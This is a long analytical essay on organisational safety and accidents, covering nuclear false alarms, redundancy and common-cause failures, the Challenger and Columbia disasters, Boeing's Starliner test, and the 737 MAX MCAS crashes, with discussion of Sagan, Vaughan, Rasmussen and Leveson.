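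The third near-accident was a false alarm from the warning system. American radars watched for missiles from the north, so the military improvised cover to the south with a station at Moorestown, New Jersey, and two others in Texas and Alabama that were supposed to confirm its reports. On 28 October, operators at Moorestown reported that a missile would hit Tampa, Florida, at 9:02 a.m., but nothing exploded. According to Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Attack on Tampa*, the false warning arose partly because a simulation tape, used to keep the system ready, was running just as a satellite appeared on the instruments. The two backup stations could not be relied on to correct the error because they never worked fully during the crisis.

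Where accounts of such incidents differ, the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, an American disarmament group, follows Sagan because he gives original sources for every incident.

Each of the three incidents had a simple remedy. The Air Force could have cancelled scheduled tests when the alert began, checked the alarm circuit at Volk Field, and kept simulations off equipment being used to detect a real attack. The launch at Vandenberg passes the counterfactual test most easily, because the Air Force had the schedule and the power to change it. The institutional explanation therefore fits each event fairly well when the events are considered separately.

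Sagan argues, about the series as a whole, that a large organisation acting in haste creates many small faults and cannot find them all before one matters. In his conclusion, quoted by Milan (2016) in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, he denies that incompetence was to blame and says the problems "reflect the inherent limits of organizational safety".

He ended up more pessimistic than Perrow, for four reasons that lecturers at UNESP, a Brazilian university, summarise in their course slides: discipline can be dangerous, people inside an organisation have conflicting interests, they face obstacles to learning from mistakes, and safety is difficult to measure. The pilots at Volk Field illustrate the danger of discipline, because they responded to the alarm exactly as they had been trained to.

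A false warning on 9 November 1979 supports his doubts about learning. Software that simulated a Soviet attack fed false data into the live warning system, a type of mistake the military had also made 17 years earlier. Missile crews went on the highest alert and the president's airborne command post took off without him, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. This time an independent check exposed the mistake. After six minutes, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles, and the leaders decided against retaliation.

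The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* reports that the defence secretary, Harold Brown, told President Carter that false warnings were virtually inevitable but that "human safeguards" would keep them from getting out of control. His position combines the two explanations, since he accepted that the system's structure would keep producing errors and relied on the institution to contain them. He was right in 1979, but his position fits 1962 less well, because the officer on the runway was improvising and the backup radars were unreliable.

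### Why redundancy can disappoint

Carriers and nuclear forces both relied on redundancy, which means having a second safeguard in case the first fails. The arithmetic looks very favourable. Suppose that each of two safeguards fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed. If the failures are independent, both will fail together with a probability of

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or one in a million.

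Independence is a strong assumption. Two alarms may share a power supply, or the same tired technician may service both. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several safeguards that they had counted as independent. Suppose that 5 per cent of each safeguard's failures have a common cause that disables the other as well. These occur 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005 of the time. The remaining failures, with a probability of 0.00095 for each safeguard, are still independent, so they coincide with a probability of about 0.0000009. Adding the two gives

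0.00005 + 0.0000009 ≈ 0.000051, or about 5 in 100,000.

The true failure rate is about 5 in 100,000, some fifty times worse than one in a million, although 95 per cent of the failures are still independent. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from the common cause. A third safeguard would cut the independent figure to one in a billion, but if the common cause disabled all three, the true rate would stay about the same. Halving the share of common causes would roughly halve the true rate.

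Three Mile Island had two emergency feedwater lines, and workers had left a valve closed on both. On the carriers, separate compartments and teams for the four arresting engines removed many common causes of failure, so the teams' separation mattered as much as their number. Rochlin and colleagues thought that all four engines could be set wrongly together only through an error in the control tower, where the Navy had placed further checks.

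Redundancy has two other drawbacks that the calculation leaves out. An extra safeguard can start an accident, as the alarm at Volk Field nearly did. And people who trust a figure of one in a million may take risks they would otherwise avoid. Leveson and colleagues therefore rank redundancy among the least effective ways to make a system safe, and prefer to remove the hazard.

The United States eventually did this with its bombers. For years it kept some of them in the air with nuclear weapons aboard, and numerous accidents resulted. Each time, at least some of the safety systems worked and prevented a nuclear explosion, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons*. In 1968 a bomber carrying four nuclear bombs crashed near Thule, Greenland, and contaminated the area. The United States ended the flights the next day. Ending them protected against every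 cause of such a crash, including those nobody had thought of. The institution had learned, though only after an accident.

### The dispute between La Porte and Sagan

La Porte replied in a 1994 journal symposium on Sagan's book. In his article, "A Strawman Speaks Up", he complained that Sagan had assembled a "high reliability theory" that the Berkeley group did not hold. The group had asked how a few organisations performed so well under difficult conditions. It had not claimed that good management would rule out accidents, or that other organisations could easily copy the carriers.

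The group's own writing partly supports him. Rochlin and colleagues called their conclusions preliminary, and described performance that "almost" matched the aim of zero errors. Bourrier likewise argues that the original concept covered only a few organisations, and that later writers corrupted it by applying it to any organisation whose work carries some risk. If La Porte is right, the carriers show only that institutional control is possible in some places, which is a weaker claim than many managers have taken from them.

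Sagan answered that a theory of reliability has to be political. The people who run a hazardous system have careers, budgets and reputations to protect, and these interests affect what they report and learn. Perrow sided with Sagan.

Near-accidents could not settle the matter, because each side could cite them as evidence. As Leveson and colleagues observe, Sagan's cases might show how lucky the United States was or how well defended the weapons were. In 1979, a check that designers had built for the purpose stopped the incident from escalating. A quick-thinking officer did so at Volk Field, and nothing stopped the launch at Vandenberg. This record favours Sagan, but he was looking for alarming cases, and safeguards that work without incident are seldom written about. Haavik (2021), in *Debates and politics in safety science*, finds that the core arguments in such debates have hardly changed.

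Leveson and colleagues reject a premise that both sides shared, that the successful organisations were running complex and tightly coupled systems. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft far apart and divide the sky into sectors that barely affect one another, which gives them time to correct mistakes. A carrier in peacetime can delay landings or send aircraft elsewhere. The last few seconds of an approach leave very little time, so this criticism seems to fit the ship as a whole better than the landing itself. Still, much of the safety came from slack that people had designed into the systems. This counts against using the carriers to refute Perrow, but it is also further evidence that coupling is partly a choice.

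The same argument limits what companies can learn from the sailor who may stop a landing. Giving junior staff the power to halt an operation works best when halting creates no new danger. The sailor can only call off a landing, which is almost always safe because there is usually little other traffic near a carrier. At a busy airport, a pilot who abandons a landing may fly into the path of an aircraft taking off from another runway, and Leveson and colleagues report recent near misses of this kind.

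They also object that reliability and safety are different. A system is reliable if it does what its designers specified, and safe if it does not cause unacceptable losses. Reactors of the Chernobyl design had a calculated time between failures of 10,000 years. The two aims can also conflict. A carrier would have fewer accidents if only its best pilots landed, and only in perfect weather, but then it could not train the others for combat. An organisation can follow all five principles and still very reliably operate a system that is dangerous by design.

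### What the Navy had that companies lack

The technology on the carriers changed slowly. Leveson and colleagues count only a few major changes in nearly 75 years. Rochlin and colleagues describe more upheaval, because jets and the angled deck forced crews to relearn how to launch, land and park aircraft, with no manual to help them. But crews then had years to practise each new method. La Porte described these organisations as having nearly full knowledge of the technical side of their work. A company developing a new aircraft or AI model cannot have that knowledge at the start, and may replace the product before gaining much of it.

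Money is a smaller difference between the Navy and a large company. The Navy could pay for months of practice and for people whose main job was to watch others, and a large company may be able to afford this too. But the company has to recover the cost from its customers, and competitors may reach them first. The Navy can cancel a day's flying because of bad weather without going out of business. Carriers would also be under pressure to act quickly in a war, but the Berkeley researchers observed them only in peacetime.

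The US Navy's SUBSAFE programme, which aims to keep submarines from flooding, shows how much it helps when safety rarely conflicts with an organisation's other goals. Leveson and colleagues consider it an astounding success that no submarine had been lost through hull failure in 45 years, but they note that preventing floods almost never conflicts with a submarine's mission. Companies, by contrast, often have to choose between making a product safer and releasing it sooner.

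Companies can still copy some of what the Navy did. They can have separate teams run separate checks, and they can protect an employee who stops work over a false alarm. Both are possible even when the technology is changing and the company has rivals, although rivals make stopping more expensive. Halting a product launch may cost a company a year's sales, whereas halting a landing delays one aircraft by a few minutes.

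Managers may also overestimate what they gain by hurrying. When Leveson and colleagues simulated NASA's programme to return people to the Moon, attempts to speed up development shortened the schedule by less than 2 per cent, because engineers had to redo so much work. The resulting design was also far less safe. An early emphasis on safety improved both the schedule and the budget. The result surprised the managers who saw it, though the simulation covered only one programme, which had no commercial rivals.

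## Challenger and Columbia: how a known fault became acceptable

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its seven astronauts. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its booster rockets. A NASA engineer had objected to the design of that joint more than eight years earlier, and inspectors had been finding damage to its seals since 1981. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986), known as the Rogers Commission, traced how NASA and the boosters' manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, came to accept the damage.

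### A joint that opened when it should have closed

Thiokol built each booster in steel segments, which crews connected at the launch site with "field joints". Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint, and putty shielded them from the burning fuel. The primary ring had to stop gas from escaping, and the secondary ring was its backup. Thiokol expected the pressure at ignition to tighten the joint around the rings.

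In 1977 Thiokol tested a booster case with high-pressure water, and the joint opened instead of tightening. The company did not think this would cause significant problems. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, called leaving the design alone "unacceptable". He wrote two more warnings, which his branch chief signed and sent to a superior in 1978 and 1979. The Rogers Commission found no reply to either, and Thiokol apparently never received them.

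The joint's opening mainly threatened the backup, a secondary ring that could lose its grip on the metal once the pressure passed about 40 per cent of its maximum. In 1980 NASA nevertheless listed the joint as having a working backup. It corrected the list in December 1982 to show that the failure of one ring could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a waiver to fly with such a joint, and an official signed one a week before a flight in April 1983. Managers at NASA and Thiokol still believed that the secondary ring would work in all but the worst cases.

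### How NASA classified the damage

Nobody had expected hot gas to touch the rings. The table lists the most important damage and NASA's response. The rings were a little over a quarter of an inch thick, and the losses are in thousandths of an inch. The nozzle joint connected the booster's case to its exhaust nozzle and also had two rings.

| Flight | Damage | Response |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | A primary ring in a field joint lost 53 | No entry in the tracking system and no report to the top-level review for the next flight |
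| 41-B, February 1984 | Primary rings eroded in a field joint and a nozzle joint | "Not a constraint to future launches" |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Soot passed the primary rings in two field joints, and heat reached a secondary ring for the first time | "Not desirable but is acceptable" |
| 51-B, April 1985 | A primary ring in a nozzle joint lost 171 and never sealed, and the secondary ring lost 32 | A "launch constraint", which the booster manager waived for every later flight |
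| 61-A, October 1985 | Soot passed the primary rings in two field joints | No mention at the top-level review for the next flight |

After 41-B, Thiokol calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 90 thousandths of an inch from a ring. In the laboratory, a ring with 95 thousandths cut away had still sealed, so the margin was about 5 per cent. On 51-B, a ring lost 171 thousandths, far more than the supposed maximum. Thiokol explained that the calculation applied only to rings that sealed, and that this one never had. It blamed the pre-launch leak check, in which technicians pumped air between the rings. The pressure had been too low to reveal a bad ring behind the putty, so NASA raised it.

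Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Rogers Commission, suggested to Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager at Marshall, that the analysis for the field joint was suspect because the analysis for the nozzle joint had failed. Mulloy replied that the field joints already had the stronger check.

But the stronger check could itself cause damage. The air blew holes in the putty, and the holes let jets of hot gas reach the ring. According to the Commission's table, one of the first nine flights had damage in a field joint. After NASA raised the pressure for those joints, six of the next 15 did. In the nozzle joints, damage went from 12 per cent of flights to 56 per cent and then 88 per cent as the pressure rose. Both organisations knew about the holes but kept the higher pressure to be sure that each ring could seal.

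By the summer of 1985 some engineers were alarmed. In July, Roger Boisjoly of Thiokol warned his vice-president that a similar failure in a field joint could cause "loss of human life". In August, Thiokol and Marshall told NASA headquarters that the weak backup in the field joint was the most critical problem, but said the shuttle was safe to fly. Thiokol set up a task force, and in October one of its managers began a progress report with the word "HELP!"

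In December Brian Russell, a member of the task force, asked for the problem to be closed in the tracking system, although nobody had solved it. He told the Commission he did so "because I was asked to". Mulloy said he had rejected the request, but staff mistakenly marked the problem as closed five days before *Challenger* flew.

### The night before the launch

On 27 January forecasters predicted about 26°F (−3°C) for the launch the next morning. The coldest flight so far had been 51-C, with its rings at 53°F (12°C), and Thiokol's engineers thought it had let the most soot past the primary rings. The company had since tested how well the rubber sprang back when the metal moved away from it. In a real booster, the ring had to seal within a fraction of a second. In the tests, the ring stayed in contact at 100°F but lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 75°F. At 50°F it had not recovered when the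 test ended after ten minutes.

That evening Thiokol's staff in Utah held a teleconference with NASA managers, which the Rogers Commission reconstructed from testimony. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, recommended against launching with the rings below 53°F. Mulloy was not convinced, because soot had also passed the rings on 61-A, at 75°F, and two laboratory tests suggested that a ring would seal at 30°F. NASA had no minimum temperature for the joints, and he objected to setting one the night before a launch. He accepted that he might have asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was "appalled" by the recommendation but would not launch against Thiokol's advice.

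Thiokol's staff left the line for about half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they felt nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior executive in the room, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then agreed to recommend a launch. They relied on tests in which a ring had sealed with an eighth of an inch cut away, and on the secondary ring as a backup.

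Lund later said that Thiokol normally had to show that its booster was ready, but that on that evening "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready". Thiokol could not prove this, and Boisjoly had no figures to offer when NASA asked him to quantify his concern.

The engineers had better evidence than they realised that cold made joint damage more likely. The participants compared only the flights with damaged field joints, at temperatures from 53°F to 75°F, and saw no pattern. Had they included the undamaged flights, they would have seen that all four flights at 63°F or below had damage, compared with three of the 20 warmer ones.

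All four cold flights came after NASA raised the pressure of the leak check, so the check might explain some of the difference. But the pattern also holds among the 15 flights with the higher pressure. All four cold flights had damage, and only two of the 11 warmer ones did. If temperature made no difference, the probability that the six damaged flights would include all four cold ones is

(6 × 5 × 4 × 3) / (15 × 14 × 13 × 12) ≈ 0.011, or about 1 in 90.

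The comparison somewhat overstates the case, because the Commission chose where to divide cold from warm after seeing the results. Still, anyone on the call could have made it by hand that night.

Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, decided not to pass the matter up to Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme. The head of space flight at headquarters, the launch director and Aldrich all went ahead without knowing that Thiokol had objected. The joint was about 31°F (−1°C) at launch.

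### How warnings lost their force

Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, first published in 1996, became the best-known explanation of the accident. Vaughan, an American sociologist, introduced the term "normalisation of deviance" for the process by which people come to treat a departure from a safety standard as acceptable because nothing has yet gone wrong. With the O-rings, it worked roughly as follows:

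1. Inspectors found damage that the design did not allow for.
2. Engineers studied it and calculated how much the ring could withstand.
3. The next flights returned safely, which seemed to confirm the calculation.
4. When a flight exceeded the limit, engineers found a special cause, corrected it and continued.
5. The greater damage became part of the experience against which they judged the next flight.

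Each step could look reasonable to the people taking it. Vaughan, in *System Effects*, adds that the warnings were hard to interpret at the time. A damaged flight might be followed by a clean one, which suggested that the latest repair had worked. An extreme result looked like a freak event, while damage came to seem normal as it became frequent. The shuttle was also still experimental in practice, so every mission had faults.

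The third step is weak because a run of safe flights is only weak evidence against a moderate risk. If the joint had a 1 in 25 chance of failing on each flight, the probability of 24 safe flights in a row would still be 38 per cent. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the Rogers Commission, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving one turn does not make the next any safer.

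Vaughan used a second term, "structural secrecy", to explain why people higher up did not intervene. It means that safety information gets lost through division of labour and reporting lines, without anyone meaning to hide it. Before each launch, the boosters went through four levels of review, and each level relied on analysis from the one below. In February 1985 a review at Marshall received an 18-page briefing that named cold as a factor in the damage to 51-C. The top-level review received one page, which did not mention temperature.

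How erosion was classified also determined what people learned about it. Aldrich testified that the booster office did not count erosion as an anomaly, so he received no anomaly reports about it. Money for new test joints went straight from headquarters to Marshall, so he did not learn of the problem through the budget either. NASA's safety staff could not make up for the missing reports, because they depended on the agency's managers for funding and could not run their own tests.

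### Did managers follow the rules or take a gamble?

According to *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter in a history of Marshall, the Rogers Commission concluded that managers knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous. Many people took this to mean that the managers had sacrificed safety to keep to the schedule.

Considerable evidence supports this reading. After 51-C, Thiokol's stated resolution of the problem was "accept risk". Two officials said NASA approved the 1983 waiver so that the next flight could go ahead, though the man who signed it denied this. Managers cited the backup ring when they needed a reason to fly, even though NASA had officially stopped counting on it. The Commission found that Thiokol's management reversed its recommendation, at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer.

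Vaughan began with much the same view, and chose *Challenger* as an example of organisational misconduct, as she recalls in *Theorizing disaster* (2004). More than a year into the work, she checked the three most controversial alleged rule violations against NASA's procedures and found that NASA had followed its rules in all three cases. She then reconstructed the decisions about the boosters from 1977 to 1985, using an archive of more than 122,000 pages and transcripts of 160 government interviews. She concluded that the accident was a "mistake, not misconduct". In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she wrote that "no one was playing 'Russian roulette'", because engineering analysis had convinced people that it was safe to fly.

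Other evidence supports her. Engineers recorded the damage openly and presented it at reviews. NASA grounded the shuttle for faults that it recognised as clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct. Even Boisjoly told the Commission that he had been comfortable flying in normal temperatures. Hardy refused to launch against Thiokol's advice, which suggests that he did not care only about the schedule.

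However, NASA's rules were less clear than her conclusion suggests. Mulloy said the dispute belonged at his level because the launch broke no formal limit. Aldrich replied that the programme required managers to report critical problems upwards, and the Commission found that NASA's rules also required Marshall to report launch constraints to Aldrich's office. Vaughan's archive also cannot fully show what managers believed, because a manager who privately thought the joint dangerous had little reason to say so in a document that justified flying.

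Normalisation explains the years from 1981 to 1985 better than it explains the decision on the night before Challenger's launch. Managers had accepted O-ring erosion because it stayed within their experience. A launch more than 20 degrees colder than any before it was outside that experience, so even by their relaxed standard they had reason to wait. They had also been advised to wait and had the power to do so. The institutional explanation is strong here, although the senior officials who later said they would have stopped the launch were speaking with hindsight.

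Waiting for warmer weather would probably have saved this crew but would not have repaired the joint. The ring that never sealed on 51-B had flown at 75°F. To prevent an accident of this kind, NASA would have had to stop flying until it had a new seal. The Commission concluded that the August 1985 briefing was detailed enough to require corrective action before the next flight.

### Columbia and the missing pictures

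*Columbia* took off on 16 January 2003. About 82 seconds later, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and struck the left wing. On 1 February hot gas entered the damaged wing as the shuttle came back through the atmosphere, and *Columbia* broke up, killing all seven astronauts.

Foam had struck shuttles since the first flight, although the design requirements did not allow it. Because the shuttles kept returning, NASA came to treat the damage mainly as something to repair between flights. In October 2002 a large piece came off the same area of the tank and dented a booster. NASA did not classify this as an in-flight anomaly, and it launched again the next month. A few days after *Columbia* was lost, shuttle programme manager Ron Dittemore held up a piece of foam and said "We were comfortable with it", as Vaughan reports.

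Engineers saw the strike on film the day after the launch but could not tell how badly it had damaged the wing. They tried three times to get the military to photograph the shuttle in orbit. Linda Ham, who led the mission's management team, looked for a formal requirement for the pictures and found none, and NASA withdrew the request. The engineers most concerned had gone through their own department instead of the shuttle programme's chain of command. The burden of proof had been reversed, as it had been in 1986. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board pointed out that the engineers had to prove they needed the pictures before they could get the evidence to prove it.

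The pictures might have helped save the crew. At the board's request, NASA studied whether another shuttle, *Atlantis*, could have rescued them, and found that a rescue would have been difficult but feasible if managers had recognised the damage early in the flight. As with the *Challenger* launch, the people deciding about the pictures therefore had a plausible alternative, though a much less certain one.

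The board concluded that NASA had not fixed the organisational causes of the *Challenger* accident. Vaughan describes how NASA created a new safety office at headquarters after 1986 but did not give it the direct authority over safety staff that the Rogers Commission had called for. Safety offices at the space centres still got their money from the activities they were supposed to check. Later decisions by the White House and Congress, including budget decisions, undid other improvements.

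The board's conclusion is not independent support for Vaughan's theory, because she testified to the board, joined its staff and wrote a chapter of its report, as she recounts in *NASA Revisited*. But the failed reforms and the missing pictures are matters of record, whether or not her theory is right.

### Drifting towards the boundary

Jens Rasmussen's 1997 paper *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* helps explain why such reforms wear off. He pictured people at work as moving within a space that has three boundaries. If they cross the first, the organisation runs out of money. If they cross the second, they have more work than they can manage. If they cross the third, the boundary of safe operation, accidents happen.

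Managers push work away from the financial boundary by demanding efficiency, and staff move away from the workload boundary by finding easier ways to do their jobs. Both tend to move the work towards the boundary of safe operation. People try many small changes, such as skipping a check that has never found anything, and keep the ones that save time or money. When a system has several safeguards, weakening one usually has no visible effect, so nobody can see how close the boundary is. A safety campaign pushes the other way, but cost and workload pressures remain when it ends. Rasmussen therefore wanted organisations to make the boundary visible to the people working near it.

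NASA's safety programme fits this model well, because the agency cut its safety staff before 1986 while increasing the number of flights. The O-rings fit less neatly, because the joint was defective from the start rather than made dangerous by years of economising. The drift was in how much damage people would accept. The model also does not predict how fast an organisation will drift or where the boundary is, so an organisation without accidents might be safe or might not have reached the boundary yet.

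Barry Turner gave a related account in 1978, arguing that disasters have a long "incubation period" during which people overlook or misread the warnings. Scott Snook studied two American helicopters that American fighters shot down over Iraq in 1994, and used the term "practical drift" for the way local habits move away from written procedures. Sidney Dekker described organisations that drift into failure under competitive pressure, with each small step making the next easier to rationalise, as Barkett and colleagues put it.

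### Did NASA learn? The Starliner test

Boeing's Starliner capsule took two astronauts to the International Space Station on 5 June 2024, on its first crewed flight. NASA had planned a stay of eight to 14 days. The propulsion system developed faults, and the capsule remained in space for 93 days before returning empty, according to Ex Terra JSC's *Report on Starliner Crewed Flight Test Investigation Released*. The astronauts came home in March 2025 in a SpaceX capsule.

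In August 2024 NASA decided to bring Starliner back without its crew, although Boeing had argued that they could return in it safely. NASA was still too uncertain about the thrusters, and its own experts disagreed with one another. Bill Nelson, then NASA's administrator, referred to both shuttle accidents when he announced the decision. NASA had treated doubt as a reason for caution, which its managers had not done in 1986 or 2003. Starliner then landed safely, but that is no better evidence of low risk than the shuttle's early flights were.

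The decision to launch the crew looks worse. Starliner had also had problems on its earlier flights without a crew. NASA chartered an independent investigation in February 2025 and published the results a year later. The investigators found "leadership missteps and cultural breakdowns" along with hardware failures and gaps in testing, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *NASA Report Reveals the Failures That Left Two Astronauts Stranded*. "While Boeing built Starliner, NASA accepted it", Jared Isaacman, the agency's new head, said in a NASA statement.

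The August decision was easier than the decision to launch, because by then the faults were obvious and NASA had another spacecraft that could bring the astronauts home. Before the launch, NASA knew the capsule had a troubled record, but it also had a strong interest in keeping Boeing as a second supplier. During the shuttle years, NASA had also kept flying with ambiguous threats, though it stopped for clear ones.

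NASA also took until February 2026 to classify the Starliner flight as a "Type A mishap", its most serious category, which includes the losses of *Challenger* and *Columbia*. Isaacman said it should have done so from the start, and blamed internal pressure to keep Boeing on board and flights on track, according to ClickOrlando's *NASA boss blasts Boeing, agency managers for Starliner's botched astronaut flight* (2026). NASA had learned to keep astronauts out of a spacecraft it did not trust, but commercial interests could still affect how it classified the problem.

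## The Boeing 737 MAX: a design that outgrew its safety assessment

Two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of false readings from a single sensor. NASA had come to accept O-ring damage as normal over several years of flights, whereas the MAX had been in service for only 17 months before its first crash. Even so, Boeing staff had raised the software's main weaknesses before any airline flew the aircraft.

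### Why Boeing added the software

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was the twelfth derivative of that aircraft. To compete with a new Airbus, Boeing gave the MAX larger engines in a different position, which changed how it handled in some conditions. According to the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022), Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with earlier 737s.

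MCAS responded to the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. When a sensor on the side of the aircraft gave a high reading, MCAS automatically pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

Boeing had a strong financial reason to make the MAX handle like the older 737, because airlines could then move their pilots across with a short computer course and no simulator training. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, is the fullest account of the programme. It describes a 2011 contract in which Boeing promised Southwest Airlines at least $1 million off each MAX if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders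 and options on 191 more, so the clause could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer, told the committee that avoiding simulator training was a "design objective".

### How Boeing expanded MCAS

Boeing designed the first version of MCAS in 2012 to counter the aircraft's tendency to pitch up at high speed. That November, a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance is based on pilots responding within four seconds. Boeing included the finding in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no evidence that Boeing told the FAA, the airlines or their pilots, though no rule required Boeing to do so.

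In June 2013, Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an older system called Speed Trim. According to their minutes, presenting it as a new function might have "a greater certification and training impact". In 2015 an engineer asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The aircraft had a sensor on each side, but Boeing delivered it with MCAS using only one of them at a time.

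In March 2016, Teal and the head of the MAX programme, Keith Leverkuhn, approved a redesign of MCAS to meet the FAA's requirements for how an aircraft behaves near a stall. The redesign let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the approval with the request.

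Once MCAS could move the tail further, the same false reading could do more harm. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if one or more parts failed, so the analysis no longer matched the design. Boeing had also not analysed the loss of one sensor followed by false readings from the other, because it judged that combination too improbable, but false readings from one sensor were enough to cause the accidents.

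During a test flight in June 2016, MCAS worked against the pilot's attempts to adjust the tail. One engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague thought it was not, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and "over time find themselves in a large mistrim", meaning a wrong stabiliser setting. This is roughly what happened in both crashes. Teal later said that when he approved the redesign, he did not know that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had needed more than ten seconds to respond.

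### One crew that recovered and two that did not

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight the sensor gave a false reading and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches.

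A different crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing 189 people.

An alert that the two sensors disagreed might have helped these crews. Boeing had discovered in August 2017 that this alert did not work on more than 80 per cent of MAX aircraft, because the software linked it to an optional display. Boeing planned to fix the fault in 2020 and told neither the FAA nor the airlines about it until after the crash. The manual it sent Lion Air in August 2018 described the alert as if it worked. The FAA did not consider the alert necessary for safety, but it was part of the approved design, so Boeing had to supply it in working order.

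In the first days after the crash, Boeing and the FAA each sent pilots advice that did not name MCAS. The FAA had mentioned it in a draft but removed it. Boeing described the system to airlines on 10 November, after some had asked. In December the FAA estimated that without a correction to MCAS there could be 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, or one every two years if spread evenly over 30 years, with more than 2,900 deaths in total. The FAA still let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and said it lacked the data to justify grounding it.

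On 10 March 2019, MCAS activated four times during the six-minute flight of Ethiopian Airlines 302, which crashed and killed 157 people. China, the European Union and Canada grounded the MAX before the FAA did on 13 March.

Some commentators blamed the pilots and their airlines. Lion Air did have a poor safety record, and its crew on 28 October left out the detail the next crew most needed. But both captains in the crashes had more than 5,000 hours on 737s. The 28 October crew recovered with the help of a third pilot, but Boeing's design depended on almost every crew recovering from a malfunction in a system most had never heard of.

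### Accidents as failures of control

Engineers traditionally explain an accident as a chain of events in which one part's failure causes the next. They then try to make the parts more reliable or add barriers between them. This works poorly for accidents like the loss of Mars Polar Lander, in which every part worked as specified. On the 737 MAX, the sensor failed, but the MCAS software followed its design, so more reliable software would still have pushed the nose down.

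In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson treats safety as a problem of control instead. Her model, called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), has three main elements:

- Safety constraints are limits on what the system may do. For MCAS, one would be that it must never push the nose down further than the pilots can correct.
- The safety control structure is the hierarchy of bodies that enforce these constraints, from the legislature to the machine. Each level sends instructions down and receives feedback from below.
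- Process models are the models of the system that controllers rely on, such as the thermostat's.

An accident happens when the structure fails to enforce a constraint, for example because one of the conditions for control is missing at some level. Leveson also stresses that a system can change while its controls stay the same. This happened in 2016, when a redesign made MCAS more powerful while the FAA officials responsible for the pilots' manual still had the weaker version in mind.

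To find hazards before an accident, Leveson's method asks how each control action could be unsafe. She gives four ways:

1. The controller does not give a command that safety requires. For example, MCAS does not lower the nose when the aircraft is about to stall.
2. The controller gives a command that creates a hazard. MCAS lowers the nose when the aircraft is flying normally.
3. The command comes too early, too late or in the wrong order. The pilots cut the power to the stabiliser only after it has moved too far.
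4. The command stops too soon or continues too long. MCAS keeps lowering the nose after the pilots have corrected it.

Boeing had considered mistaken activation in its hazard assessment, and an engineer had asked about repeated activation, so staff found both dangers without Leveson's method. A better method might have made the dangers harder to dismiss, but somebody with authority would still have had to act on them.

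The table shows the control structure for the MAX.

| Controller and what it controlled | Instructions | Feedback | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress over the FAA | Laws and budgets | Reports and hearings | The FAA turned from penalties to counselling and training, and did not evaluate whether this improved safety |
| The FAA over Boeing | Design rules and approvals | Safety analyses and test results | Key officials did not know of the redesign, and Boeing did not pass on the ten-second result |
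| Boeing's managers over its engineers | Budgets, deadlines and the goal of no simulator training | Test reports and engineers' concerns | The chief project engineer approved the redesign without knowing three of its main dangers |
| Boeing over airlines and pilots | Manuals and training | Reports from flights and maintenance | The manual left out MCAS and described an alert that usually did not work |
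| Pilots over the aircraft | Controls and cut-off switches | Instruments and alerts | No display showed that MCAS was acting |
| MCAS over the tail | Commands to the stabiliser | One sensor | The sensor gave false readings |

This analysis shares a weakness with Perrow's theory. An investigator who knows the outcome can always find inadequate control somewhere, because any accident means that some constraint was not enforced. A fair test would be whether people using Leveson's method on a new design find dangers that others miss.

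The table also does not rank the faults by importance, which requires the counterfactual test. If MCAS had compared the two sensors and switched itself off when they disagreed, both aircraft would probably have survived. Boeing had already fitted the second sensor, and an engineer had raised a question about the first. A better evaluation of the FAA's enforcement policy would have been much less certain to prevent either crash.

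### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

The FAA delegates some of the checks on a new aircraft to some of the manufacturer's employees, whom it authorises to confirm on its behalf that the design meets federal rules. At Boeing these employees are called authorised representatives, and the company pays them.

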